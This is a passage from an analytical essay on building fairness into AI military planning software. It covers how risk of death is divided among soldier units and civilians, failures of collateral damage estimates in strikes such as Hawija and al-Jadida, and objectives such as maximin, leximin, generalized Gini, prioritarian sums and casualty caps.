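Checking more groups doesn't always help. Suppose a river divides the town into two banks with 200 residents each. One language has 160 speakers on the east bank and 40 on the west, and the other has 40 on the east and 160 on the west. The 40 minority speakers on each bank live around the bridge, and Plan 4's shelling of the bridge kills ten from each minority. An auditor who compares the banks finds a risk of 5 per cent on each, and comparing the languages also gives 5 per cent for each. Neither comparison shows that the 80 people by the bridge face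 a risk of 25 per cent.

Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. They studied classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as good and bad credit risks, and showed how to check a very large number of overlapping groups. Just 20 yes-or-no attributes give more than a million possible combinations.

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, extended the approach to software that makes a series of decisions. Kearns is one of the paper's authors. They give each state features, such as the demographics of the people it affects, and a function *g*(*s*) that equals 1 if state *s* belongs to group *g* and 0 if it doesn't. A group's value under a policy π is the expected total reward from its states:

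$$V^g(\pi)=E\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\,g(s_t)\right]$$

The aim is to maximise total reward while keeping every group's value above a floor, α. The method is a repeated game between two parts of the program, a learner and a regulator. In each round, the regulator finds the group furthest below the floor and increases the weight on that group's rewards. The learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the new weights. The regulator finds the worst-off group by solving an optimisation problem, so it doesn't have to check a million groups one by one. For groups that combine yes-or-no attributes, the computation provably grows with the logarithm of the number of groups if the program can solve both problems efficiently.

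The experiment used a simpler version of the algorithm that is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. The software moved around a small network and earned 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 points a step, depending on which group its location belonged to. Without a fairness constraint, the best policy was to go to a 0.3 location and stay there. With a floor of 0.04 points a step for each group, all three groups reached it within a few rounds. Higher floors reduced the total reward, until eventually every group received the same amount. The experiment shows that the floors work, but its three groups did not overlap, so it did not test the intersectional part, which only the proofs support.

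Anyone adapting this method to wartime deaths would again have to account for the difference between counts and rates. The formula uses a total for each group. In the experiment, one group contained a single location, and the software had to visit it far more often than any other to bring the group up to the floor. But if every group had the same limit on total deaths, checking subgroups within a town would add nothing. The 80 people by the bridge can't suffer more deaths than the whole town, so they would be within the limit whenever the town was. Setting each group's limit in proportion to its size would solve this, and Eaton and colleagues do allow different thresholds for different groups.

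The algorithm guarantees the floors only on average across the mixture of policies it produces. An equal mixture of Plans 1 and 2 gives every soldier an average risk of 16 per cent, but whichever plan is carried out, one unit faces a 30 per cent risk. The paper's remedy is to penalise each policy for falling short of the floor and give it no credit for exceeding it, so that good policies can't cancel out bad ones.

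### Deaths and other harms

*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) defines civilian harm as damage, injury or death that adversely affects civilians, their buildings or their infrastructure. A planner that counts only deaths leaves out the injury and damage. In June 2015 a Dutch air strike hit an Islamic State (ISIS) car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The Dutch peace organisation PAX attributes at least 85 civilian deaths to the strike. Of the 119 victims that PAX and its partners interviewed, at least 101 had property lost or damaged and at least 108 had lost their livelihood.

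Including these harms means deciding how they compare with death. Suppose Plan 4 would also drive 300 residents from their homes, and Plan 3 would drive out 40. If five displacements count as much as one death, a resident's burden under Plan 4 rises from 5 per cent to 20, and the rule selects Plan 3 instead. If it takes ten displacements to equal a death, the burden is 12.5 per cent and the rule still selects Plan 4. No option is neutral, because ignoring displacement gives it a weight of zero.

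### One operation or a whole campaign

The harm may also be small in each operation but large in total. The research organisation RAND studied the 2017 battle for Raqqa, in Syria, and concluded that the US-led coalition had paid close attention to the risk of civilian casualties in each strike but largely ignored the long-term effect on livelihoods. According to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022), the fighting left 60 to 80 per cent of the city uninhabitable. McNerney and colleagues recommend that the US military assess the cumulative effect of its targeting decisions.

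The time horizon can also reverse a choice between plans. In the earlier example of a force that has to mount the same attack twice, if Plan 4 is unlawful, a planner that minimises the highest risk in each operation chooses Plan 3 both times. A North soldier's risk over the two operations is then 1 − 0.82² = 32.8 per cent. If the units instead take turns under Plans 1 and 2, every soldier's risk is 31.4 per cent, and expected deaths fall from 78 to about 71. But taking turns is fair only if the second operation takes place. If the war ends after the first, North's soldiers will have faced a 30 per cent risk and South's only 2 per cent.

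Designers must also decide whether the planner should count danger that people have already faced. If North led yesterday's attack under Plan 1 and the planner considers only today's risk, it picks Plan 4. If it counts from yesterday morning, a North soldier's total risk under Plan 4 is 39.8 per cent, so the planner picks Plan 2, which brings the total to 31.4 per cent in both units. Records of past danger should be kept for each person rather than each unit. If an attack kills 30 of North's soldiers, the army may replace them with recruits who have faced no danger, and the danger their predecessors faced gives these recruits no claim to rest.

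### Whose risks the planner includes

Leaving a group out can change the plan more than any choice of weights. Suppose South unit belongs to an ally and the planner covers only the army's own soldiers and the town. The highest risk in its calculation under Plan 2 is then 2 per cent, so it picks Plan 2 and exposes the allied soldiers to a 30 per cent risk. Suppose instead that the town's residents are foreign civilians and the planner leaves them out. If it minimises the largest number of deaths in any one group, it picks Plan 4 instead of Plan 3, and the most residents die under Plan 4.

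It makes more sense to leave out enemy soldiers who are still fighting than to include everyone. Suppose these soldiers face a 60 per cent risk under Plans 1 to 4 and 45 per cent under Plan 5. A planner that gave them equal standing would choose Plan 5, in which 80 of its own side's soldiers die. It still makes sense to include enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, because the law protects them.

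McNerney and colleagues found that the US military doesn't always know how many civilians its partners' operations kill. If an AI planner relied on US records, assigning a dangerous attack to a partner could remove the expected civilian deaths from its forecast without saving anyone.

### What collateral damage estimates leave out

All of this depends on forecasts of who will die. For civilians near a target, US forces use a procedure called collateral damage estimation, which has five levels of analysis (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015). At each level, analysts draw a hazard area around the target. If it contains no civilian buildings or other objects of concern, they rate the risk as low and stop. Otherwise they move to the next level, which involves more detailed analysis and tighter restrictions on the weapon.

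The measure of risk depends on the level. At the first three levels, the hazard area ends where a person standing in the open would have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth level, the standard is less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings, on the assumption that civilians are sheltering inside. Only the fifth level is a casualty analysis. A strike that passes at an earlier level therefore has no estimate of deaths, and a planner would be wrong to treat the missing estimate as zero.

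The method also leaves out deaths from secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition, deaths from weapons that malfunction, and deaths of people who happen to be walking or driving past. It isn't required for tank guns, machine guns and most guns on aircraft. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a July 2024 edition of the instruction and still covers the method's limitations and exclusions.

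Some of the best evidence on how forecasts compare with results comes from Azmat Khan's New York Times investigation of December 2021, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. Khan obtained 1,311 of the US military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, and reporters visited about a hundred strike sites. The table combines some of the investigation's cases with figures from PAX and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ISIS Explosives Contributed to 105 Civilian Deaths in March Airstrike*. The damage forecast in the last row comes from IBTimes UK's *Battle for Mosul*.

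| Strike | Expectation beforehand | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hawija, June 2015 | No civilian deaths | Up to 70 (military investigation); at least 85 (PAX) |
| Tokhar, July 2016 | No civilians present | 7 to 24 (military investigation); more than 120 (Khan) |
| Zerai, Mosul, January 2017 | No civilian deaths | 16 |
| Al-Jadida, Mosul, March 2017 | Damage to at most 20% of the building | 105 |

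These cases show how forecasts go wrong, but not how far off the average forecast is, since we know about them because they went badly. In al-Jadida, the forces did not know that 137 civilians were sheltering on the lower floors or that the building contained explosives. At the sites that reporters visited, failure to detect civilians contributed to nearly three-quarters of civilian deaths and injuries, and secondary explosions contributed to half, with some overlap.

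Khan found that at least half of the visited strike sites with secondary explosions were places such as bomb factories, where the military could have predicted a further blast. After Hawija, the chief of targets wrote that secondary effects are "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy", according to The Intercept (2022), which may be true of their exact size. Reuters (2026) reported that outdated targeting data may have led to the February strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed scores of children. The Pentagon was still investigating in March.

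### How forecast errors move risk

An army knows where its own soldiers are and counts its own dead carefully, but it knows much less about civilians. This can distort the comparison between groups, which might still hold if forecasts were equally wrong about everyone. Suppose the true number of deaths in the town is four times the forecast under every plan. The planner applies its fairness rule correctly and still picks Plan 4, under which residents have a forecast risk of 5 per cent but a real risk of 20 per cent, the highest of any group. Eighty of them die. Under Plan 3, 32 would have died, and nobody's risk would have exceeded 18 per cent.

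Hawija fits this pattern. Most of the dead were from displaced families who couldn't afford rent and were squatting in empty houses near the factory. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, told the Dutch parliament that other displaced people had probably died too, but that nobody in the community could identify them. The forecast therefore left out the displaced people living there, and the death count probably left out some of them.

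Such gaps can persist because forecasters learn from past counts. Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* calls this "a vicious cycle" because a military that undercounts deaths after its strikes will probably underestimate them before the next ones. Where no journalist or aid group had already investigated on the ground, Khan found almost twice as many civilian deaths as the military had acknowledged. A 2018 study quoted by Defense Daily found that nobody had ever calibrated the estimation process against real-world data. Defense Daily also reports that the Pentagon calls the process rigorous and says it routinely updates the method with analysis of strikes.

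Searching for a better plan can make forecast errors worse. Before the Hawija strike, analysts changed the choice of munitions until their model showed no civilian deaths, the only result the Dutch would accept. A planner that compares thousands of options does the same thing faster, and the option with the lowest forecast harm will often be one whose harm it has underestimated.

McNerney and colleagues recommend using a range of estimates when assessing civilian casualties after a strike. A planner could also use ranges beforehand, judging each group's risk by the upper end of its range. If the upper estimate for the town were four times the central one, and the soldiers' estimates were exact, the planner would pick Plan 3. This protects people the army knows little about, but it puts soldiers at greater risk. If the central forecast turned out to be right, six more soldiers and twelve fewer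 residents would have died under Plan 3 than under Plan 4.

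## Choosing an objective that favours those at greatest risk

After designers decide whose risks to compare, they must choose the formula the planner will use to weigh them. Common choices are maximin, leximin, the generalized Gini function and the prioritarian sum. All four give extra weight to the people in most danger, but they differ in how many additional deaths they permit to make those people safer.

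### Maximin

Maximin is the rule from the last section that makes the highest individual risk as low as possible. If $r_i$ is person *i*'s risk, the planner solves

$$\min_{\text{plans}}\ \max_i\ r_i$$

The name "maximin" comes from problems about benefits, where the aim is to maximise the minimum. Its best-known defender is the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not about single decisions such as choosing a battle plan. But contractualists who measure the strength of each person's complaint by the level of risk that person faces reach the same rule for single decisions.

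In the five-plan case, maximin selects Plan 4, which has 12 more expected deaths than Plan 1 and five times as many in the town.

With five plans, the software only has to compare five numbers. A real planner may have to choose continuous quantities, such as how much artillery support each unit gets, and the person at highest risk can change whenever those quantities do. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Optimization*, describe the standard way around this, which is to add a variable *z* that bounds everyone's result. For risks, the problem becomes

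$$\min z\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i\le z\ \text{ for every person } i$$

If the risks depend linearly on the choices, this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even when it is very large.

One objection to maximin is that it ignores how much a plan raises the risk to everyone else. Suppose another plan would expose all 600 people to a risk of 13.9 per cent. Maximin would rank it above Plan 4 because it lowers the soldiers' risk from 14 per cent to 13.9. On average, 0.2 fewer soldiers and 35.6 more residents would die. No human staff would propose such a plan, but software that searches through thousands of options might well find one like it.

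The equal-risk rule had a related fault, since it ranked a plan with everyone at exactly 14 per cent above Plan 4. Parfit named this the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture. If equality is valuable in itself, then making some people worse off and nobody better off is in one way an improvement. Maximin ranks those two plans equally, so it neither favours levelling down nor rules it out.

Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, brought maximin into planning software with an addition that deals with levelling down. They consider a policy π that affects *n* parties, where ψ(*i*, π) is the expected total reward of party *i*, and maximise

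$$V(\pi)=\min_i \psi(i,\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_i\psi(i,\pi)$$

The number ε is positive but tiny, so the sum matters only when two policies are equally good for the worst-off party. If one policy is better than another for some party and worse for none, its minimum is at least as high and its sum is higher, so it has the higher score. The best policy is therefore Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. In terms of risk, the planner minimises the highest risk plus ε times the average risk. The average is 8 per cent under Plan 4 and 14 per cent under the levelled-down plan, so Plan 4 comes first.

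Zhang and Shah mention in a footnote that a larger ε can trade fairness against overall performance. In the five-plan case, Plan 4 is best until ε reaches 4, then Plan 3 until ε reaches 12, and then Plans 1 and 2. An ε of 4 means accepting a four-point rise in the highest risk to lower the average by one point.

Their test was a simulated factory in which work cells on an assembly line shared a limited resource. With four cells and 20 units of the resource, the expected rewards were as follows.

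| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 180.41 | 198.45 | 216.49 | 234.53 | 829.88 |
| Highest total | 117.44 | 184.20 | 290.69 | 444.08 | 1,036.41 |
| Regularised maximin | 250.59 | 250.59 | 250.59 | 250.59 | 1,002.36 |

The fair policy more than doubled the worst-off cell's reward and reduced the total reward by 3.3 per cent. The reduction was small here because the software could move the resource in small amounts and randomise between actions. A planner with five fixed plans cannot do this, and the same objective raises expected deaths by a third.

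The exact method solves a linear programme whose variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state. It took 22 minutes on this problem. Zhang and Shah's faster method is a two-player game, much like the one between Eaton and colleagues' learner and regulator. One player picks policies, and the other picks the cell on which to judge them. The method starts with a few policies and cells and adds better choices for either player until neither can improve. This took 35 seconds and left the worst-off cell with 239.87, about 4 per cent below the best possible.

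### Leximin and the generalized Gini function

Leximin extends maximin by breaking ties. It compares the highest risk under each plan, then the second highest if those are equal, and so on through all 600 people. Plan 4 and the plan that puts everyone at 14 per cent tie for the first 200 people. The 201st faces 5 per cent under Plan 4 and 14 per cent under the other plan, so leximin picks Plan 4. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) calls the rule leximax and points out that it considers all disadvantaged people but requires solving a sequence of problems. The software minimises the highest risk, holds that result fixed, minimises the next highest, and so on.

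Leximin doesn't answer the objection that a small reduction in the highest risk can greatly increase the risk to others. It ranks a plan with a 13.9 per cent risk for everyone above Plan 4, because it compares the highest risks first and the new plan's is a tenth of a percentage point lower. That difference settles the choice, however uncertain the forecasts are, and the software never compares the risks to residents.

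The generalized Gini function takes everyone into account at once. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train software that serves several users. It sorts people from worst off to best off and gives each position in the order a weight, with the largest weight on the worst-off. For risks, with $r_{(1)}$ the highest and $r_{(n)}$ the lowest, the planner minimises

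$$G=w_1r_{(1)}+w_2r_{(2)}+\dots+w_nr_{(n)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0$$

Siddique and colleagues want a fair objective to have three properties, and this one has them all. Efficiency means it never favours a plan over one that is better for someone and worse for nobody, which holds because the weights are positive. Impartiality means swapping two people's risks doesn't change the score, which holds because of the sorting. Equity means the score improves when some risk moves from a person in more danger to a person in less, without reversing their order, which holds because the weights decrease.

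The weights also determine which familiar rule the function resembles. With nearly equal weights, it is close to a count of deaths. With almost all the weight on the first position, it becomes maximin, and putting a small equal weight on each of the remaining positions gives Zhang and Shah's version. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, it becomes leximin.

In the five-plan case, the 100 people at highest risk are always one unit of soldiers, the next 100 are the other unit, and the 400 residents face the lowest risk. One weight for each group is enough to show how the choice of plan changes.

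| Weights (first 100, next 100, last 400) | Plans 1 and 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Plan 5 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 143 | Plans 1 and 2 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 66 | 60 | 62 | 123 | Plan 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 98 | 94 | 90 | 203 | Plan 4 |

The first two rows show that the weights can have unexpected effects. Raising the middle weight from 1 to 1.5 gives more protection to the second most endangered unit, but it also leads the planner to put one unit at 30 per cent risk again. Sixteen soldiers in the second unit die under Plan 3 and only two under Plan 1, so the higher middle weight counts against plans that share the danger.

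Another oddity is that a person's weight depends on other people's risks. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, and South's risk under Plan 3 rises from 16 to 19 per cent. North, still at 18 per cent, drops to second place, and its soldiers' weight falls from 3 to 2. Somebody who cares about inequality may accept this, since inequality is a relation between people. It is harder to accept if you think an 18 per cent risk of death is bad for a soldier regardless of the risk to other units.

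### The prioritarian sum

Prioritarians give more weight to people who are worse off in absolute terms, so one person's weight doesn't depend on how others are doing. A simple version adds the squares of the risks to the expected deaths:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i r_i+k\sum_i r_i^2$$

The planner picks the plan with the lowest score. Squaring makes high risks count disproportionately, and the priority weight *k* sets how strong this effect is. A small increase in a person's risk counts in proportion to $1+2kr_i$. When *k* is 3, an extra percentage point counts 2.8 times as much for someone already at 30 per cent as for someone at no risk.

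For Plan 1, the sum of squares is 100 × 0.30² + 100 × 0.02² + 400 × 0.01² = 9.08. The table gives this sum for every plan and the resulting scores for three values of *k*.

| Plan | Expected deaths | Sum of squared risks | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 3 | Score, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 36 | 9.08 | 45.1 | 63.2 | 108.6 |
| 3 | 42 | 5.96 | 48.0 | 59.9 | 89.7 |
| 4 | 48 | 4.92 | 52.9 | 62.8 | 87.4 |
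| 5 | 83 | 32.02 | 115.0 | 179.1 | 339.2 |

Moving from Plan 1 to Plan 3 adds six expected deaths and lowers the sum of squares by 3.12, so it is worthwhile once *k* exceeds 6/3.12 = 1.92. Moving from Plan 3 to Plan 4 adds another six but lowers the sum by only 1.04, so *k* must exceed 6/1.04 = 5.77. If the planner must choose one plan instead of drawing lots, it never picks Plan 5. It picks Plan 1 or 2 when *k* is below 1.92, Plan 3 when *k* is between 1.92 and 5.77, and Plan 4 when *k* is above 5.77.

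This formula handles the objections to maximin better. Because every person's term grows with that person's own risk, making someone worse off for nobody's benefit always worsens the score. Plan 4 therefore beats both the plan with everyone at 14 per cent and the one with everyone at 13.9 per cent, whatever the value of *k*. When the risks depend linearly on the planner's choices, the problem is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software also solves efficiently.

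But there is no obvious value for *k*, and squaring is only one way to penalise high risks. Engineers often use a related family of objectives called alpha fairness, which has a parameter α. When α is 0, only the total counts, and as α approaches infinity, the objective becomes maximin. Chen and Hooker comment in their guide that it is unclear how to interpret α in practice. It is also unclear how to interpret *k* until someone works out the trade-offs it implies.

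Borrowing a value of α from another field doesn't help. Proportional fairness (α = 1), a common choice in communication networks, picks Plans 1 and 2 when applied to people's chances of survival, because a soldier with a 70 per cent chance still has most of the chance that anyone else has. The objective favours Plan 3 only once α is slightly above 2.

All these formulas also give the same weight to a resident and a soldier at equal risk. Since the residents are the safest group under every plan, they get the lowest weight, and favouring those at greatest risk means favouring soldiers over civilians. Walzer and Luban would think this the wrong way round. Designers who agree with them can give residents' terms extra weight. When *k* is 3, for example, counting each resident's term twice raises the score of Plan 3 to 68.4 and that of Plans 1 and 2 to 67.4, so the planner goes back to exposing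 one unit to a 30 per cent risk.

### Fairness over a whole campaign

A planner that is fair in every decision can still be unfair over a campaign. In the earlier example of two attacks, where Plan 4 was unlawful, applying maximin to each attack separately left North's soldiers in more danger than taking turns would have.

Zhang and Shah (2015), in *On Fairness in Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, study this difference in general. Some of their criteria apply maximin to total rewards over a whole operation, and others, which they call greedy, apply it at each step. The greedy criteria are quicker to compute, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. However, Zhang and Shah conclude that these criteria can lower both the system's performance and the worst-off party's expected total. They recommend greedy criteria only where every decision must be fair, as with traffic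 lights, where a schedule that is fair over the day may still keep some drivers waiting a very long time.

Planning for the whole campaign creates a different problem, because the planner may have reason to abandon a fair plan halfway through. Suppose it decides that North will lead the first attack and South the second. After the first attack, it recalculates, counting only the risks still to come. Plan 2 now looks bad because it would expose South soldiers to a 30 per cent risk, so the planner switches to Plan 3. A North soldier's risk over both attacks becomes 1 − 0.70 × 0.82 = 42.6 per cent, against 17.7 per cent for a South soldier. This is worse for North than either taking turns or using Plan 3 twice.

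Siddique, Weng and Zimmer discuss the same problem for the generalized Gini function, using a small example in which the best policy from the first state is no longer best from the second. This dynamic inconsistency, as decision theorists call it, means that programmers can't directly use dynamic programming, the usual method of working backwards from the final step. Siddique and colleagues prove that the inconsistency disappears if the objective is the long-run average reward in a system that can keep returning to earlier situations. That result is of little help in war, because campaigns end and deaths can't be reversed.

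A more practical remedy is to record what each party has already received. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) add accumulated rewards to the state so that the software can make up for earlier inequality. They show that policies using this history can be fairer than those based only on the present, and that randomised policies can be fairer than fixed ones. Their software also learns policies for a range of weights in one neural network, and it found fairer solutions than existing methods in three test domains. With a military planner built this way, someone could compare the plans that different weights produce before committing to one.

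In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) make the decisions of a trained policy fairer without changing the policy itself. They train a second network, QFair, to estimate how each possible action would affect a fairness score, given what each party has accumulated so far. The system multiplies the original policy's probability for each action by a factor based on that estimate. In their experiments, this substantially improved the fairness score while keeping performance on the original task competitive.

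An army could in principle adjust a planner this way without retraining it. But the method needs separate rewards for each party while the system is running, so it would not work on a simulator that reports only total deaths. It also works by multiplying the original policy's probabilities, so if training to minimise deaths has reduced the probability of Plan 3 to zero, that probability stays at zero.

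Sometimes a planner doesn't need a fairness formula. In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) study systems with a central platform and many participants, such as a taxi company and its drivers. They prove that if the participants are interchangeable, the fairest policy is the one with the best average result among policies that treat all participants alike. If the platform has its own reward, the policy balances that reward against the average. The proof covers any fairness measure that doesn't depend on which participant gets which result, and that never falls when everyone does better or when results become more equal. Randomly swapping participants' places in a policy gives everyone the same expected result, the average, so the only remaining way to improve the policy is to raise that average. Tu and colleagues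 tested their method on machine replacement and a model of New York taxis, and it balanced fairness and efficiency better than the alternatives they tried.

North and South might count as interchangeable if they have similar training and equipment, but the town does not, because its residents can't take a turn leading the attack. The theorem could therefore make it simpler to divide danger within the force, but the trade-off between soldiers and residents would remain.

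### Fair risks or fair outcomes

The squares in the prioritarian sum apply to the risks people face before a battle. Afterwards nobody has a 30 per cent risk of death, since each person is either alive or dead. A planner can therefore apply a fairness formula *W* to people's expected results, or apply it to each possible outcome and then take the average:

$$\text{ex ante: } W\big(E[u_1],\dots,E[u_n]\big)\qquad\qquad \text{ex post: } E\big[W(u_1,\dots,u_n)\big]$$

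Here $u_i$ is how well things turn out for person *i*. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, give an example that shows why the order matters. Two people live two kilometres apart, say, and a coin toss decides which of them gets a clinic next door. Each has an expected distance of one kilometre, and no other location would make the larger expected distance smaller, so the coin toss is as fair as possible ex ante. But one person always ends up two kilometres from the clinic, twice as far as if it stood halfway between them.

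The better order may depend on what people care about. Zhang and Shah's 2015 paper recommends the ex ante version for customers of a cloud computing service, who care about the average service they get over time. It recommends the ex post version for an assembly line, where the slowest cell in each run holds up all the others.

Ex post formulas give strange results when risks are lethal. Under ex post maximin, any outcome with even one death is as bad as possible for the worst-off person, so the planner tries to maximise the probability that nobody dies. If people's risks were independent, that probability would be less than one in a billion billion under every plan in the table. The planner would then choose between plans based on tiny differences in that probability.

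An ex post prioritarian has a different problem. Let *a* be the value that the prioritarian formula gives to a person's survival and *b* the lower value it gives to that person's death. The expected value of a plan is then

$$\sum_i\big[(1-r_i)\,a+r_i\,b\big]=na-(a-b)\sum_i r_i$$

The only part of the formula that varies between plans is the sum of the risks, which is the expected number of deaths. The formula therefore ranks plans by expected deaths and ties Plans 1 and 2, however strongly it favours the worse off. Its curvature gives the worse off extra weight, but when only two results are possible, any curve through them gives the same ranking as a straight line. This assumes that people are otherwise alike. A prioritarian who also considers how long people have lived might count the death of a 19-year-old more heavily than that of a 60-year-old, but that weight would be the same whether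 or not the army had spread the danger evenly.

The QFair paper's claim that optimising expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" is too strong as a general claim. The paper argues that because welfare is a nonlinear function of people's results, designers must use the ex ante order and optimise the welfare of expected returns instead. But Zhang and Shah's 2015 paper proves that the expected minimum is never higher than the minimum expectation. If a policy gives the worst-off party 10 points on average, whoever that party is each time, every party must expect at least 10. A good ex post result therefore guarantees an ex ante result at least as good, but the coin toss for the clinic shows that the reverse is false.

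Siddique and colleagues are right that a policy with the highest expected welfare may not have the highest welfare of expected returns, but this doesn't show that the policy is unfair. Their advice is better suited to a wartime planner with a prioritarian objective, because the ex post version of that objective, expected welfare, doesn't depend on how the danger is spread.

Ex post fairness can also be much harder to achieve. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) compares a decision maker who divides a fixed budget among *n* claims that arrive one at a time with a "prophet" who sees all the claims in advance. A decision maker who knows the probabilities can guarantee at least half the prophet's ex ante score under alpha fairness, for any α. The ex post guarantee falls to 1/*n* of the prophet's score when α is above 1, or a tenth with ten claims.

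The ex ante result has a limitation for software that learns from a simulator. If the software has only samples, not the true probabilities, then for α above 1 no finite number of samples guarantees more than 1/*n*. Dütting and colleagues describe worst cases, and most real problems will be easier, but this limitation is a reason to test whether a planner trained to protect the worst-off has learned to do so.

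The main objection to the ex ante order is that it can favour a plan that turns out worse whatever happens. Suppose one of two soldiers must carry out a fatal task. The officer can name one of them at once, or can draw lots, which takes time and leads to a minor wound for the survivor. Whoever loses the draw, the result is one death and one wound, compared with one death if the officer chooses. An ex ante formula with enough weight on high risks still favours the draw, because it reduces one soldier's risk of death from 100 per cent to 50. Defenders can reply that giving both soldiers a chance has a value that a casualty list doesn't record.

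People don't seem to apply one order consistently. In *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues report an experiment in which participants most commonly picked the ex ante fair option before they knew the outcome, then switched to the ex post fair option once they did. A commander might similarly approve a plan because it spreads the risk fairly, then want to change it once one unit starts taking most of the losses.

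### Equal risks and catastrophes

Before anyone wrote fairness into planning software, decision analysts debated whether a preference for equal risks made sense. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this preference has a surprising consequence if all that matters about an outcome is the number of deaths. A case with two people shows why.

Let their independent risks of death be *p* and *q*, and let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the values of outcomes with no deaths, one death and two deaths. Both people die with probability *pq*, neither dies with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and exactly one dies the rest of the time. The expected value is

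$$E[u]=u_0+(p+q)(u_1-u_0)+pq\,(u_0-2u_1+u_2)$$

Now hold the expected number of deaths, *p* + *q*, constant and make the risks more equal. Only the last term changes, and *pq* is largest when *p* = *q*. Preferring equal risks therefore requires $u_0-2u_1+u_2$ to be positive, or equivalently

$$\tfrac12u_0+\tfrac12u_2>u_1$$

Someone who prefers equal risks must prefer an even chance of two deaths or none to one certain death, and so must be risk-seeking about the number of deaths. Most people who worry about catastrophes would instead accept one certain death to avoid the chance of two. Keeney concluded that risk equity conflicts with aversion to catastrophes.

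The generalized Gini function illustrates the result when a planner applies it ex post. Suppose it gives the worse-off of two people a weight of 2/3 and the better-off a weight of 1/3, and counts survival as 1 and death as 0. One certain death scores 1/3. An even chance of no deaths or two deaths scores 1/2, so the gamble ranks higher.

Survey evidence suggests that this would be unpopular. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) reports a survey that asked people to choose between such prospects. A majority were averse to catastrophes and did not show the preference associated with equal risks.

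In *Equity in Risk Bearing*, Broome (1982) argued that Keeney's conclusion about gambling is invalid, because utility functions of this kind are incompatible with valuing fairness. In a variation on the two-person case, exactly one of the two people must die, and the victim is either named outright or chosen by a coin toss. One person dies either way, so a function of the number of deaths can't distinguish the two options. Yet many people think the coin toss is fairer, as Peter Diamond had argued in 1967. They can think so without liking to gamble with the number of deaths, because they care about each person's chance of dying, which the function omits.

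Later work put fairness into the model explicitly. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Fishburn (1984) worked out which of six plausible conditions for equity between two people at risk are compatible. Keeney and Robert Winkler then developed a model for evaluating loss of life, ex ante equity and ex post equity in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985).

Keeney's result does not apply to the ex ante prioritarian sum, because the sum depends on each person's risk as well as the total. A planner that uses it can favour equal risks without favouring gambles on the number of deaths. But the sum gives no extra weight to avoiding catastrophes. North's 30 per cent risk under Plan 1 could mean that each soldier faces a separate danger, in which case the unit would usually lose between 21 and 39 people, or that there is a 30 per cent chance of all 100 dying together.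 Plan 1 gets the same score in both cases, so designers who want to avoid losing a whole unit at once have to add a term to the objective or impose a separate limit.

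## Setting casualty caps for each group

A casualty cap is a limit on the deaths a plan may cause in one group, however well the plan does otherwise. Suppose the designers allow 20 expected deaths in each unit and 10 in the town. Plans 1 and 2 each exceed the cap for one unit, Plan 4 exceeds the town's, and Plan 5 exceeds both units'. Only Plan 3 remains, with 42 expected deaths, six more than Plan 1. A priority weight of 3 leads to the same plan, but most commanders would find a limit of 20 deaths much easier to understand and explain.

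Whoever sets the caps still has to decide how much of the risk each group should fairly bear. A cap of 20 deaths among 100 soldiers allows each soldier a 20 per cent risk of death, and a cap of 10 among 400 residents allows each resident a 2.5 per cent risk. At these caps, a soldier's risk is eight times a resident's.

### How a planner handles a cap

For a series of decisions, designers can add caps to the Markov decision process, which otherwise scores every action with a single reward function. The result is a constrained Markov decision process. Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, use it to translate principles of fairness into a form that software can follow. It has an extra cost function for each thing the designers want to limit. If $C_i(s,a)$ is the expected number of deaths in group *i* when the planner takes action *a* in state *s*, and $d_i$ is that group's cap, the planner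 solves

$$\max_\pi\ E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i\ \text{ for every group } i$$

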